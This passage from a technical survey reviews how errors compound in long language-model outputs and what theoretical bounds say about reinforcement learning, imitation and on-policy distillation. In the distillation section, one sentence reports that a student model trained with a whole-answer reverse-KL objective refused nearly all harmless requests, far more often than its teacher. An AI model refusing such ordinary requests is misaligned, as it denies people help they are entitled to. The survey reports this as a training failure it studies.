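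LeCun's formula also has no term for the training method, so it would apply equally to a person who made mistakes at a constant rate and never checked their work. It holds e, the error rate per token, fixed as answers get longer. In Foster and colleagues' analysis, however, training on answers twice as long halves e if mistakes are evenly spread. If e is 0.05/n for answers of n tokens, about 95% of answers are correct at any length.

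### Can later text repair a mistake?

A model that reasons in writing can write down a wrong estimate and later replace it. A commenter in the online discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* points out that the probability of error then rises and falls, so it does not have to increase steadily with length.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes an alternative to LeCun's formula in which the text is either on track or off track. At each step, it goes off track with probability e and gets back on track with probability r, so in the long run it is on track a fraction r/(e + r) of the time. With e = 0.001 and r = 0.01, this fraction levels off at about 91%, while LeCun's formula gives a less than 1% chance of still being on track after 5,000 tokens. Miranda suggests testing which formula fits systems that can check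 their work, but reports no results. A model can correct a sum before giving its answer, but some errors with effects outside the text cannot be undone, such as an agent sending the wrong email.

### Do a few tokens carry most of the risk?

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reject the premise that every token is equally risky. In their model, an answer has k "key" tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, with an error rate of e_key. The other tokens have a much lower rate, e_non, so that

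$$P(\text{correct})\approx(1-e_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}.$$

The prediction depends on how k grows with n. The table gives the probability of a correct answer if each key token has a 1% error rate and the other tokens are never wrong.

| Number of key tokens | 1,000-token answer | 10,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 9% of them | 40% | 0.01% |
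| The square root of n | 73% | 37% |
| 30 at any length | 74% | 74% |

Arbuzov and colleagues expect k to grow more slowly than n and perhaps level off. But the main measurement they cite is that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context. If that share is the same at every length, the chance of success still decays exponentially, only more slowly. They acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates on the same benchmark. The model therefore shows how reliability could hold up in long answers, but it is not evidence that it does.

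Error accumulation also depends on the structure of the task. Majumdar (2026) proves in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* an upper bound on accumulated error when tokens depend mainly on nearby ones, and a lower bound when dependencies span the whole output. An ideal checker that corrects the text at intervals reduces the error.

### What early experiments found

*Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a model writes worse after its own text than after real text. The researchers trained a transformer on Wikipedia articles and gave it the first 20 tokens of an article. The next 20 to 60 tokens came either from the real article or from the model. The researchers then scored the 20 tokens the model wrote after that.

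Using real text improved the scores by only about 1%, and the gain did not grow with the length of the text. Passages of up to 100 tokens gave similar results. Human raters saw a gap of about 1% in quality and 3% in consistency with the earlier text. Shuffling the words of the real text lowered one score by 6% to 10%, but the damage faded as the model generated more text, an effect He et al. call self-recovery.

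As they note, a model that ignored all earlier text would also pass this test. The automatic scores mostly measure overlap with real writing, so they could miss a false statement or a contradiction.

In 2022, Arora and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They had GPT-2 continue 20,000 Wikipedia passages to at most 512 tokens, and compared its next-token probabilities with those of a stand-in expert. If errors did not accumulate, the total error on GPT-2's own text would equal its average error per token on the expert's text multiplied by the length. The measured total grew faster, at a rate the paper describes as near-quadratic. It exceeded this product by 61% with greedy decoding, 39% with ordinary sampling and 25% with sampling at a temperature of 1.2.

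These numbers are far below the worst case. At 512 tokens, the quadratic bound allows a total error 512 times the linear amount, while an excess of 61% means a total 1.6 times that amount. The paper also found that the excess grew nearly in a straight line with length. If it reached 61% at 512 tokens, going from 256 to 512 tokens would multiply the total error by about 2.5, compared with 2 for linear and 4 for quadratic growth.

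The design also makes the result hard to interpret. The expert was a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia, and the tested GPT-2 was not trained on that expert's text. Part of the measured error therefore reflects a difference in training data. The expert's predictions may also be poor on the strange text that the tested model sometimes produced, so a disagreement there does not show which model was wrong.

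The loss was the log ratio of the two models' probabilities, which has no upper limit. A few tokens to which GPT-2 assigned almost no probability could make up most of the total. The proof of the quadratic bound assumes that the loss at each step is at most one, so a similar curve does not confirm the theorem.

Much of the excess came from the decoding method. With greedy decoding, GPT-2 fell into loops, and the paper's measure of repeated four-token sequences was 0.90, compared with 0.03 for human text. Raising the temperature reduced both the repetition and the excess error without changing the model. But the 39% excess under ordinary sampling suggests that GPT-2 accumulated some error.

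In one experiment, He and colleagues avoided the mismatch in training data by training a small model on text sampled from a larger one, which made the larger model its expert. The small model's next-token error was at most about 3% greater on its own text than on the expert's, and this gap did not grow with length. However, the passages were much shorter than Arora and colleagues', so slow accumulation over hundreds of tokens could have gone unnoticed.

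### What happens when a model sees its own mistakes?

In 2025, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* tested directly whether past mistakes cause new ones. Each model received a dictionary that assigned common five-letter words values from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model had to add the value of a given word to a running total. The prompt supplied the plan and all the necessary knowledge, so the model only had to carry out the plan.

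Without written reasoning, nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. A turn counts as correct under this measure if the model adds the right value to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one mistake does not automatically make later turns count as wrong.

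To find the cause, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, smaller models still did worse than at the start, so length alone lowered their accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect in this case. But as the share of errors rose, accuracy fell for the large models too.

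The paper calls this self-conditioning, and suggests that a model trained to continue text also continues a pattern of mistakes. Self-conditioning is a clear case of compounding error. Qwen3 models that reason before answering were largely unaffected, and their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong.

The researchers also read descriptions of agents' failed runs on more realistic tasks. They judged that self-conditioning may have contributed to about 48% of failures on simulated household tasks, 33% on online shopping and 20% on a general assistant benchmark. These are rough estimates, because nobody reran the tasks with the earlier mistakes removed.

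### Reinforcement learning or extra computation?

The Qwen3 reasoning models were trained partly with reinforcement learning, and the paper suggests that this may have made them pursue the right answer instead of continuing the pattern. Another explanation it offers is that the models may have treated each turn afresh because the software deleted their reasoning from earlier turns.

Extra reasoning alone did not remove self-conditioning. Gemma 3 models prompted to reason step by step still became less accurate as the history contained more errors. But this comparison also changed the model family and kept earlier reasoning, including its mistakes, in the visible history. A shorter visible history also helped models without reasoning, so self-conditioning can apparently weaken without any reinforcement learning.

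Computation clearly helps with a different problem, doing many steps in one answer. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add even a handful of values at once. Prompting models to reason raised that number substantially, with no further training. Spending the same number of tokens on parallel answers and taking a majority vote helped Gemma 3 only slightly, so the steps apparently have to build on one another.

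The experiments therefore do not show that reinforcement learning eliminates self-conditioning. To show that, researchers would have to train the same base model with and without reinforcement learning, then give both versions the same history and the same amount of reasoning.

### Hard steps and longer tasks

One way to prevent self-conditioning is to start a fresh call to the model for every step. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried this on a puzzle in which two rows of checkers swap places. The prompt explained the best strategy, and each call showed only the current board. Separate calls usually worked better than one long answer, but the model could no longer notice and undo an earlier mistake.

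Errors were concentrated on a few hard moves. On the 168-move puzzle with 12 checkers on each side, OpenAI's o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves but got some wrong more than half the time. Majority voting cannot fix a move that the model usually gets wrong, so Pushkin and Abbé had the model plan eight moves ahead whenever its votes disagreed, so that a later contradiction could reveal a mistake. The success rate rose from 16% with voting alone to 56%.

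The result supports Arbuzov and colleagues' idea that a few decisions account for most of the risk. It also limits their claim that such errors usually differ between attempts, which would let voting remove them.

Models that reason can also become less reliable on long tasks before they make any mistake. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned on, to calculate chains of 24 or 48 numbers, each from the one before. The first 24 steps were identical in both, but the model got all of them right in 87% of runs with the shorter chain and only 72% with the longer one. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, lengthening the chain from 48 to 96 steps lowered success on the first 48 by about 31 percentage points.

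Earlier wrong numbers in the answer cannot explain this, because a run counts as failed at its first wrong number. The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although for Qwen3-8B they added only 144 tokens. When Zhao gave that model the correct 24th number and asked for the second half as a separate task, its error rate fell to about that of the short task. This may be because the list was shorter or because the model's earlier reasoning was gone.

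### How agents' success falls with task duration

The research organization METR runs AI agents on software tasks and records how long each task takes a human expert. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which a fitted curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that agents have a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. A constant risk would make an agent's 80% horizon about a third of its 50% horizon, but METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that it was only a quarter to a sixth as long. Success therefore falls more gradually around the 50% horizon than a constant risk would imply.

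Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, in which the risk of failure can change over time. A shape parameter of 1 means constant risk, and a lower value means the risk falls. The estimates were between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted this analysis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and gave up his earlier hypothesis.

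The next table compares the predicted success rates. The middle column uses the average slope of about 0.6 from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), so doubling a task's duration multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

| Task duration relative to the 50% horizon | Constant risk | METR's average slope | Weibull with shape 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 99.3% | 98.2% | 95.7% |
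| One quarter | 84% | 77% | 74% |
| The same | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times | 6% | 23% | 20% |

Hamilton found that METR's type of curve and the Weibull curve fit the data about equally well. The two curves differ most for very short tasks, where failures are rare and hard to measure. According to Ord, the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the one from METR's curve.

The success curve can flatten as tasks get longer even if an agent's risk of failure never falls during a task. Suppose half of all tasks carry a constant 10% risk of failure per minute and the other half a constant 1%. Among short tasks, the success rate falls by about 5.5% per extra minute. Among hour-long tasks, it falls by only about 1%, because nearly all the successes are on the easier kind. Zhao proves that the curves fitted to METR's data are consistent with a constant risk within each task, or even a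 rising one.

Tasks do differ this much. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao used repeated attempts at the same task to help separate differences between tasks from changes within them, and found no evidence that the risk falls within a task. In the main analysis of METR's newer dataset, the risk appeared to rise for nine of ten leading models, but it did so for none of them when Zhao used only tasks that people had actually timed. The method also assumes that the start of a long task is as hard as the same steps in a short one, which was not true in Zhao's experiment.

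METR's measurements are also limited here because they use human working time, which measures a task's difficulty rather than how many tokens or steps the agent needs. METR considers its estimates above 16 hours unreliable. As its tasks become too easy for the best models, the results also depend more on how researchers analyze the data. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

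### Which growth law fits best?

The evidence suggests that agents' success rate on software tasks falls more slowly than exponentially with task duration. This pattern holds across a collection of tasks, so the risk of failure within a single task could still be constant or rising. These data show no evidence of a quadratic law.

The evidence for compounding error is strongest for models that answer without written reasoning and can see their earlier answers. These models become more likely to err at each step as their past mistakes accumulate, so total error grows faster than linearly with length, although the experiments do not establish that it grows quadratically. These results are from 2025, and newer models can do much more without written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts that model's 50% time horizon without written reasoning at probably 15 to 40 minutes,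 but does not test how past mistakes affect the model.

For models that reason before answering, the risk of an error at each step can also rise on long puzzles, but the main causes found so far are longer inputs and a few hard steps. Showing such a model how to recover from its own mistakes would not necessarily help with either.

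## What do the bounds for reinforcement learning promise?

Like online imitation learning, reinforcement learning trains on states the learner itself reaches. But no expert labels those states, so the linear bound for online imitation learning, μHε′, does not apply to reinforcement learning.

A reinforcement learning bound compares the learner with the best available policy under the given reward, whereas an imitation bound compares it with the expert. A perfect copy of people who get the egg question right two times in three has zero regret relative to them, but it is 33 percentage points less accurate than a policy that always answers correctly. The best policy under a given reward can still do badly at anything the reward omits.

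### The identity behind both kinds of bound

Both families of bounds rest on the performance difference lemma, which compares any policy π with a starting policy π₀. Let V(s) be the expected remaining reward when π₀ acts from state s onward, and let Q(s, a) be the same quantity when the next action is a and π₀ acts after that. The advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is how much better the action a is than π₀'s average choice. The lemma is

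$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[A(s_h,a_h)\big],$$

where the average is over the states and actions that π produces.

With a pass-or-fail score, V is the probability that π₀ passes if it continues from the text so far. Suppose that after "Three boxes of", π₀ writes "four" with probability 0.9 and "five" with probability 0.1, and that it goes on to pass 70% of the time after "four" and 10% of the time after "five". Its chance of passing before it chooses is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64, so the advantage of "four" is 0.7 − 0.64 = 0.06 and the advantage of "five" is 0.1 − 0.64 = −0.54.

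The proof is short for text, because the chosen token fixes the next state. Each advantage is then the change in π₀'s chance of passing from one state to the next. When we add the changes over a finished answer, all the intermediate values cancel, which leaves

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}A(s_h,a_h)=\text{score}-V(s_1).$$

The right-hand side, averaged over the answers that π writes, is J(π) − J(π₀). If transitions are random, each change equals the advantage only on average, but the terms in the sum still cancel in the same way.

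If π₀ is the expert and π the learner, the lemma gives the sum of one-step changes from which the bound μHε′ follows. In reinforcement learning, π₀ is the model before an update and π the model after it. The update raises the expected reward if the new model's choices have a positive average advantage in the states it now reaches. This requires no expert, but the learner has to estimate the advantages from scores.

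### What a policy-improvement bound contains

The data for those estimates usually come from an earlier policy, while the lemma averages over the new policy's states. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, use the lemma, which they credit to Kakade and Langford (2002), to bound the effect of this mismatch. If a learner estimates π₀'s advantages and then looks for the policy π̂ with the highest estimated total, its shortfall from the best policy is

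$$\max_{\pi}J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;2H\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{cov}}\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{est}}}+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{alg}}.$$

The estimation error, ε_est, is the mean squared error of the estimated advantages on the data. The coverage ratio, C_cov, is the largest ratio of how often any policy could visit a state and action to how often that pair appears in the data. The mean squared error on the states and actions any policy visits is therefore at most C_cov·ε_est. The bound includes a factor of H because errors add up over the steps, and a factor of 2 because the learner may undervalue the best policy and overvalue the one it picks. The last term, ε_alg, is the loss from failing to find the policy with the highest estimated total.

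Besides its linear factor of H, this bound depends on C_cov, which can grow exponentially with H. Each state in a text contains its whole history, so covering the states means covering entire answers. Suppose a task needs 100 correct decisions and the data come from a model that makes each one correctly with probability 0.9. A policy that always decides correctly produces the right sequence about 38,000 times as often as it appears in the data. With a ratio of 1, guaranteeing a loss of at most 10 percentage points requires the typical error of an estimated advantage to be below 0.0005. With a ratio of 38,000, the error must be below 0.000003. The theorem's ratio must also cover every other policy, which makes it even larger.

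### The cost of finding a success

The same arithmetic determines how many attempts the model needs to find a reward that comes only at the end. The model makes all 100 decisions correctly with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about once in 38,000 attempts. In the simplest policy-gradient method, each update is the score times the gradient of the answer's log probability, so an attempt that scores zero doesn't change the model.

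| Chance of each decision being right | Attempts per success, 100 decisions | Attempts per success, 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10³⁰ | 10³⁰¹ |
| 0.9 | 38,000 | 6 × 10⁴⁵ |
| 0.99 | 2.7 | 23,000 |
| 0.999 | 1.1 | 2.7 |

A good base model (the model from which reinforcement learning starts) can therefore remove nearly all of this burden. How much it helps depends on its coverage, the probability it gives to the good answers that later training must find.

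In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) bound the number of scored attempts needed to train models that apply a softmax to weighted, fixed features. They assume that each prompt has one correct answer of H tokens, with k options per token, and that some setting of the weights makes every correct token score higher than the alternatives by at least γ. On prompts where the base model gives the correct answer with probability α, a variant of policy gradient reduces the error to ε with about (1/α + 1/ε)/γ² scored attempts, up to logarithmic factors.

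The average error over all prompts depends on the prompts with the lowest α. Suppose the base model has at least a 1% chance of success on 95% of prompts and is no better than random guessing on the rest. Reaching a 10% error rate takes on the order of 100/γ² attempts. Getting below 5% can take kᴴ/γ² attempts, or about 10³⁰/γ² for 100 tokens with two options each. The paper proves that no other algorithm with the same access to the base model and the final scores can do much better in the worst case. Better pretraining doesn't remove this barrier, because if there are too few labeled examples to guarantee an error below ε, any pretraining method that outputs such a base model can leave it no better than random guessing on a fraction ε of the prompts.

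The barrier is a worst-case result, so it doesn't rule out tasks in which practice on solvable prompts makes harder ones solvable. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also estimated Qwen3-8B's chance of solving each problem in a mathematics set, before and after post-training. Post-training raised the chance on many problems, but on the hardest ones the estimate was zero both before and after. Because the estimates came from a limited number of attempts, they can't distinguish zero from a very small chance.

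### Scores and samples have separate costs

A developer may pay a person to score an answer but can generate another answer cheaply. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) therefore count scores and samples separately in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* They study models whose log probabilities shift linearly with d features of the whole answer. Here the coverage ratio is the largest factor by which the target policy raises any answer's probability above the base model's.

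A standard method that scores whatever the current model writes can need as many scores as the coverage ratio. An earlier method that deliberately seeks informative answers needs only about d²/ε² scores regardless of the ratio, but nobody knows how to run it efficiently. Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm must either score at least an eighth of all possible answers or draw a number of samples that grows with the coverage ratio, up to limits set by d and by the penalty described below. This worst case has a single prompt and one hidden good answer.

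The paper's algorithm, SpannerSampling, keeps both quantities near these limits. It first draws many pairs of answers from the base model and collects scores only for pairs whose features differ in a way that earlier pairs did not cover. The number of scores stays bounded however many pairs it draws. It then fits a reward function, samples from the base model, and keeps answers with a probability that rises with their predicted reward, ignoring predictions where the scored pairs give too little information. Its running time is polynomial in the coverage ratio, so it is efficient only if the base model already has reasonable coverage.

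The target in this guarantee is also weaker than the best possible policy. It maximizes the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model, a penalty that developers commonly use to keep a model from drifting too far. With a pass-or-fail reward, the resulting policy multiplies the odds of passing by e^(1/β). At β = 0.1 that factor is about 22,000:

| Base model's chance of passing | Target policy's chance of passing |
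|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.6% |
| 1 in 38,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.0002% |

In the bottom row, a learner can match its target almost perfectly and still fail nearly every time.

### Does next-token training provide coverage?

Chen and colleagues measure coverage by the share of the source's answers that the model makes at least N times rarer than the source does:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N=\Pr_{y\sim\text{source}}\left[\frac{P_{\text{source}}(y\mid x)}{P_{\text{model}}(y\mid x)}\ge N\right].$$

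The paper proves that good coverage, meaning a small value when measured against a policy that does the task well, is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to succeed. This method draws about N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. If the training text solves a task 10% of the time, and only 0.1% of its answers are 100 or more times rarer in the model than in the text, the best of about 1,000 attempts fails on roughly 1% of prompts. The link to reinforcement learning is less certain, and the paper says only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary.

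Next-token training favors coverage because of the log loss. If a model gives a recorded answer a probability N times lower than the source does, its loss on that answer is log N higher than the source's, so a model that does this to many answers cannot have the lowest loss. Unlike the KL divergence, coverage counts a badly predicted answer only once, however long it is. For a model with d parameters and fixed features, Cov_N is at most of order d/n after training on n answers, apart from terms that grow logarithmically with H and n. In Chen and colleagues' graph-reasoning experiments, coverage at the end of training did not depend on length. During training it sometimes got worse while the KL divergence kept improving, so the checkpoint with the lowest loss is not always the best starting point for reinforcement learning.

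This guarantee assumes that the model class contains the source and that training finds the lowest loss. With ordinary stochastic gradient descent, a factor of H can return, because a few prompts produce very large gradients and require a lower learning rate. Rescaling the gradients removes this factor. The guarantee also assumes that the source gives good answers with reasonable probability, since training on text can't provide coverage of solutions that the text doesn't contain.

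Together with the base-model barrier, this suggests that more pretraining data reduces the share of prompts that reinforcement learning cannot reach, but that each remaining prompt can still take exponentially many attempts.

### Does scoring every step help?

Scoring each step would greatly reduce the number of queries. In Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's model, a checker that reports after every token whether the answer is still correct reduces the worst-case number of queries from order kᴴ to order Hk. With two options per token and 100 tokens, the learner needs a few hundred queries instead of 10³⁰, before multiplying by 1/γ². Such a checker is a strong assumption, because it has to detect a mistake as soon as it happens.

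Jia and colleagues nevertheless prove that, for learning from recorded trajectories, total scores are almost as informative as step-by-step ones. Their method finds the step rewards whose sums best match the recorded totals. With n trajectories and M candidate reward functions, the error in the estimated value of any policy is at most of order

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{cov}}\log(M/\delta)}{n}}$$

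with probability at least 1 − δ. One might expect positive and negative errors at different steps to cancel in the recorded totals and reappear under a new policy. But if many trajectories pass through the same state, what comes after it is independent of what came before, so the later errors cannot reliably offset the earlier ones.

This argument is much weaker for text, where no two different histories share a state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that, at the level of tokens, covering states and actions amounts to covering whole answers. Their theorem also concerns recorded data, whereas the exponential scaling comes from having to find successes. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu point out that this search is still necessary even with an accurately learned reward model.

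Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that explores on its own. If it sees only final scores, about C·H³/ε² trajectories are enough, apart from a factor for the complexity of the function class. C is the coverage ratio of the best possible data distribution, which is a property of the task. The bound is encouraging for tasks where different routes lead to the same states. For text, suppose that for each of the kᴴ possible answers, some policy produces it with certainty. Any data distribution gives at least one answer a probability of k⁻ᴴ or less, so C is at least kᴴ. The paper also constructs a two-step task with d reward parameters where learning from final scores requires exponentially many samples in d, while learning from step scores requires only about d²/ε².

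Developers can also derive step scores from final ones by having a model finish the same partial answer many times and recording how often it passes. The performance difference lemma shows that the advantages of any policy π₀ add up to J(π) − J(π₀), so maximizing their total also maximizes the true reward. Jia and colleagues prove that maximizing total Q values instead can favor a worse policy. Suppose a ten-step answer can earn any grade from 0 to 1. One answer has an expected grade of 0.6 after every step, including the last, so its Q values add up to 6. Another has an expected grade of 0.1 until the last step and ends with 1, so its Q values add up to 1.9. Advantages rank the two answers correctly, but they are too small to measure by sampling if the model finishing the answers almost never passes.

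### When is checking easier to learn than generating?

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) question in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* whether reinforcement learning with a learned reward model should have any advantage over training the policy directly on the same data. Given records of which of two answers people preferred, a developer can fit the policy to them directly, or first train a reward model on them and then use reinforcement learning to train the policy on that model's scores of its answers. The reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the records do, and sampling answers from the policy adds none. If the reward models and policies can express the same set of functions and both optimizations are exact, the two methods produce the same policy.

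Swamy and colleagues also doubt the usual argument for interaction, that a learner sees its own mistakes and learns to recover, because a language model can't take back a token. This objection is weaker for models that can correct themselves in later text.

In their explanation, reinforcement learning can have an advantage because checking an answer may be simpler than producing one. To judge routes through a maze, a learner only needs to know that a good route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to walk the maze, it needs to know the right direction at every junction. If simpler functions take less data to learn, training can produce an accurate judge from records that would not be enough to learn the policy. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward.

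Swamy and colleagues tested this on text summaries, where training through a reward model had consistently done better. They predicted that the benefit would disappear when generating a summary was no harder than checking one. With two-word summaries, the benefit fell to about 1% at most. It also disappeared when the reward was word overlap with a reference summary, because a judge would then have to know the reference and could copy it. The two-word test is ambiguous, since short answers also leave little room for errors to build up, but the overlap test avoids this problem. A much smaller reward model also picked good summaries about as well as a large one, which suggests judging them is fairly simple.

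The equivalence theorem does not apply when a program tests each new answer, because each test result adds information that was not in the original data. Reinforcement learning can then outperform imitation of that data even if generating an answer is no harder than checking one, as long as the model sometimes produces an answer that passes.

### Full reasoning traces or final answers only

Imitation also has strong guarantees when correct reasoning is available to copy. In *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) consider a deterministic expert that gives its answer after H steps. They limit the model class's VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The number of examples the learner needs does not depend on H if it sees complete reasoning traces. If it sees only the final answers, the number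 can grow at essentially any rate from constant to linear in H, depending on the class.

In *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026) reach the best possible rate for two-token vocabularies by training several models on random resamples of the traces and choosing each token by majority vote. For 1,000-step traces and 99% confidence, 18 models are enough. A single model that reproduces every training trace can need more examples by a factor of order log H, because it must be right at every step of a new trace. The vote is right whenever most of the models are right at that step, even if different models are wrong at different steps.

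These results bound the number of examples, not the computing time needed to find a model that fits them. Linear growth in the number of examples with final answers is therefore compatible with the exponential number of attempts in reinforcement learning. A learner in Hanneke and colleagues' setting can compare every candidate model with the known answers, however much computing time that takes, whereas a reinforcement learner has to generate a successful answer before it has anything to learn from. Complete traces remove the need for that search, but a person or another model must first have solved the problems.

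## Does training on the model's own outputs bring the gain that theory predicts?

DAgger's linear guarantee comes from training a learner on the states it reaches itself, which for a language model means training on its own text. An early attempt at this was scheduled sampling, from 2015. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) lists it among the direct responses to exposure bias. Scheduled sampling replaces some recorded tokens in the model's input with tokens the model generated. The training target remains the recorded next token, which may no longer fit the changed input. If the recorded answer starts "Three boxes of four" and the model's own first word is "Twelve", the model learns to write "boxes" after "Twelve".

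On-policy distillation solves this problem by having a teacher model supply the target. Zhang credits Agarwal and colleagues (2023) with moving distillation to the student's own outputs. The student writes an answer, the teacher computes next-token probabilities at each position in it, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. The student then writes new answers. This is the closest language-model counterpart of DAgger, but it usually trains only on recent answers, whereas DAgger keeps the data from every round.

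The training loss for a student π with teacher π_T is

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\rho}\left[\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_h),\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid s_h)\big)\right],$$

where s_h is the prompt x plus the first h − 1 tokens of the answer y, and ρ is the policy that writes the answers. In ordinary distillation, ρ is the teacher, and D is usually the forward KL divergence, from teacher to student. In on-policy distillation, ρ is the student, and D is usually the reverse KL, from student to teacher. If the teacher's full probabilities are available, a developer can combine either direction with either writer.

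Thinking Machines scores each token by the log of the teacher's probability minus the log of the student's, and gives the token no credit or blame for anything that follows. DAgger also trains on each expert label without counting its later effects. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (Strauss, Fowl and Razin, 2026) shows that looking further ahead can do harm. A reverse KL over whole answers favors tokens after which the student already agrees with the teacher, even if the teacher rarely chooses those tokens. A student trained this way refused nearly all of a set of harmless requests, although its teacher refused only 17.5%. Token-level training did not have this problem.

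### What the best-known comparisons measured

Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on recorded answers to 400,000 prompts, and it scored 60% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised the score to 70%. Reaching 70% by further fine-tuning on recorded answers would have taken about 2 million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much compute as on-policy distillation, depending on whether one counts the compute used to generate the recorded answers.

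The 2 million figure is extrapolated from the earlier training curve. The two methods also differ in other ways besides the source of the text. QwQ-32B generated the recorded answers, while Qwen3-8B scored the student's answers, and the direction of the KL divergence changed. The comparison did not vary the length of the answers.

A second experiment compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning. The researchers trained a base model by reinforcement learning, then used it as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy reached the teacher's level in 7 to 10 times fewer steps than reinforcement learning had taken. Both methods train on the learner's own text, so the source of the text cannot explain the difference. Distillation was probably faster because it scores every token, while reinforcement learning gives only one score per answer. This experiment did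 not vary length either.

Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting of earlier skills than training on other people's text. But training on a model's own text does not always prevent forgetting. When Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own answers, the model got worse at following instructions. The company's explanation is that each small batch shifts the model slightly, so the recorded answers gradually stop matching what the model would write.

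Chu and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) and summarized their findings as "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". Their claim is about how well a model performs when the rules of a task change. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues used synthetic tasks and trained without long written reasoning.

Later work reduced or reversed this advantage by changing the fine-tuning data. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the failure to training with the same instructions every time. With varied instructions and written reasoning, fine-tuned models matched or beat reinforcement learning, including on harder tasks. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning generalized as well as reinforcement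 learning when its data came from an equally large number of attempts, and better when the data also came from several sources.

These rebuttals suggest that much of the reported gap came from the data rather than from whether the model wrote the text it trained on. But they test changed instructions and harder problems, so they provide little evidence about how errors grow as outputs get longer.

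### Changing the writer and the objective separately

The most careful comparison is by Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*. They trained small student models on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems, and independently varied which model wrote the training text, the KL direction and the learning rate. Each setting had three runs of 150 training steps. In the main experiments, the teacher had 8 billion parameters and the student had 1 billion.

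The best average accuracy was 72% when the student trained on its own text and 73% when it trained on the teacher's. The training objective made a larger difference. Forward KL gave 71% to 73% with either model's text, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72% and was sensitive to the learning rate.

Forgetting depended mainly on the learning rate. Average scores on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 percentage points at the lower rate, but fell by 11 to 14 points at a rate five times higher. In a finer comparison on arithmetic, students trained on the teacher's text forgot slightly less than students trained on their own outputs at nearly every learning rate, the opposite of what Shenfeld and colleagues' result would suggest.

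Training on the student's own text did help on harder problems. The arithmetic task was to reach a target using three numbers, and the researchers also tested the students on problems with four. Students trained on their own text scored 10% to 15% higher on the four-number problems, with either KL direction. But this advantage did not reliably last through a later round of reinforcement learning, after which some students trained on the teacher's text did best.

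The KL direction affects how much training changes each token's score. Under forward KL, the gradient is the difference between the student's and teacher's probabilities. Under reverse KL, the gradient is scaled by the student's probability, so the score of a token the student rarely writes barely changes. If the teacher chooses a token 20% of the time and the student 0.07%, the initial push toward the teacher is about 50 times stronger under forward KL.

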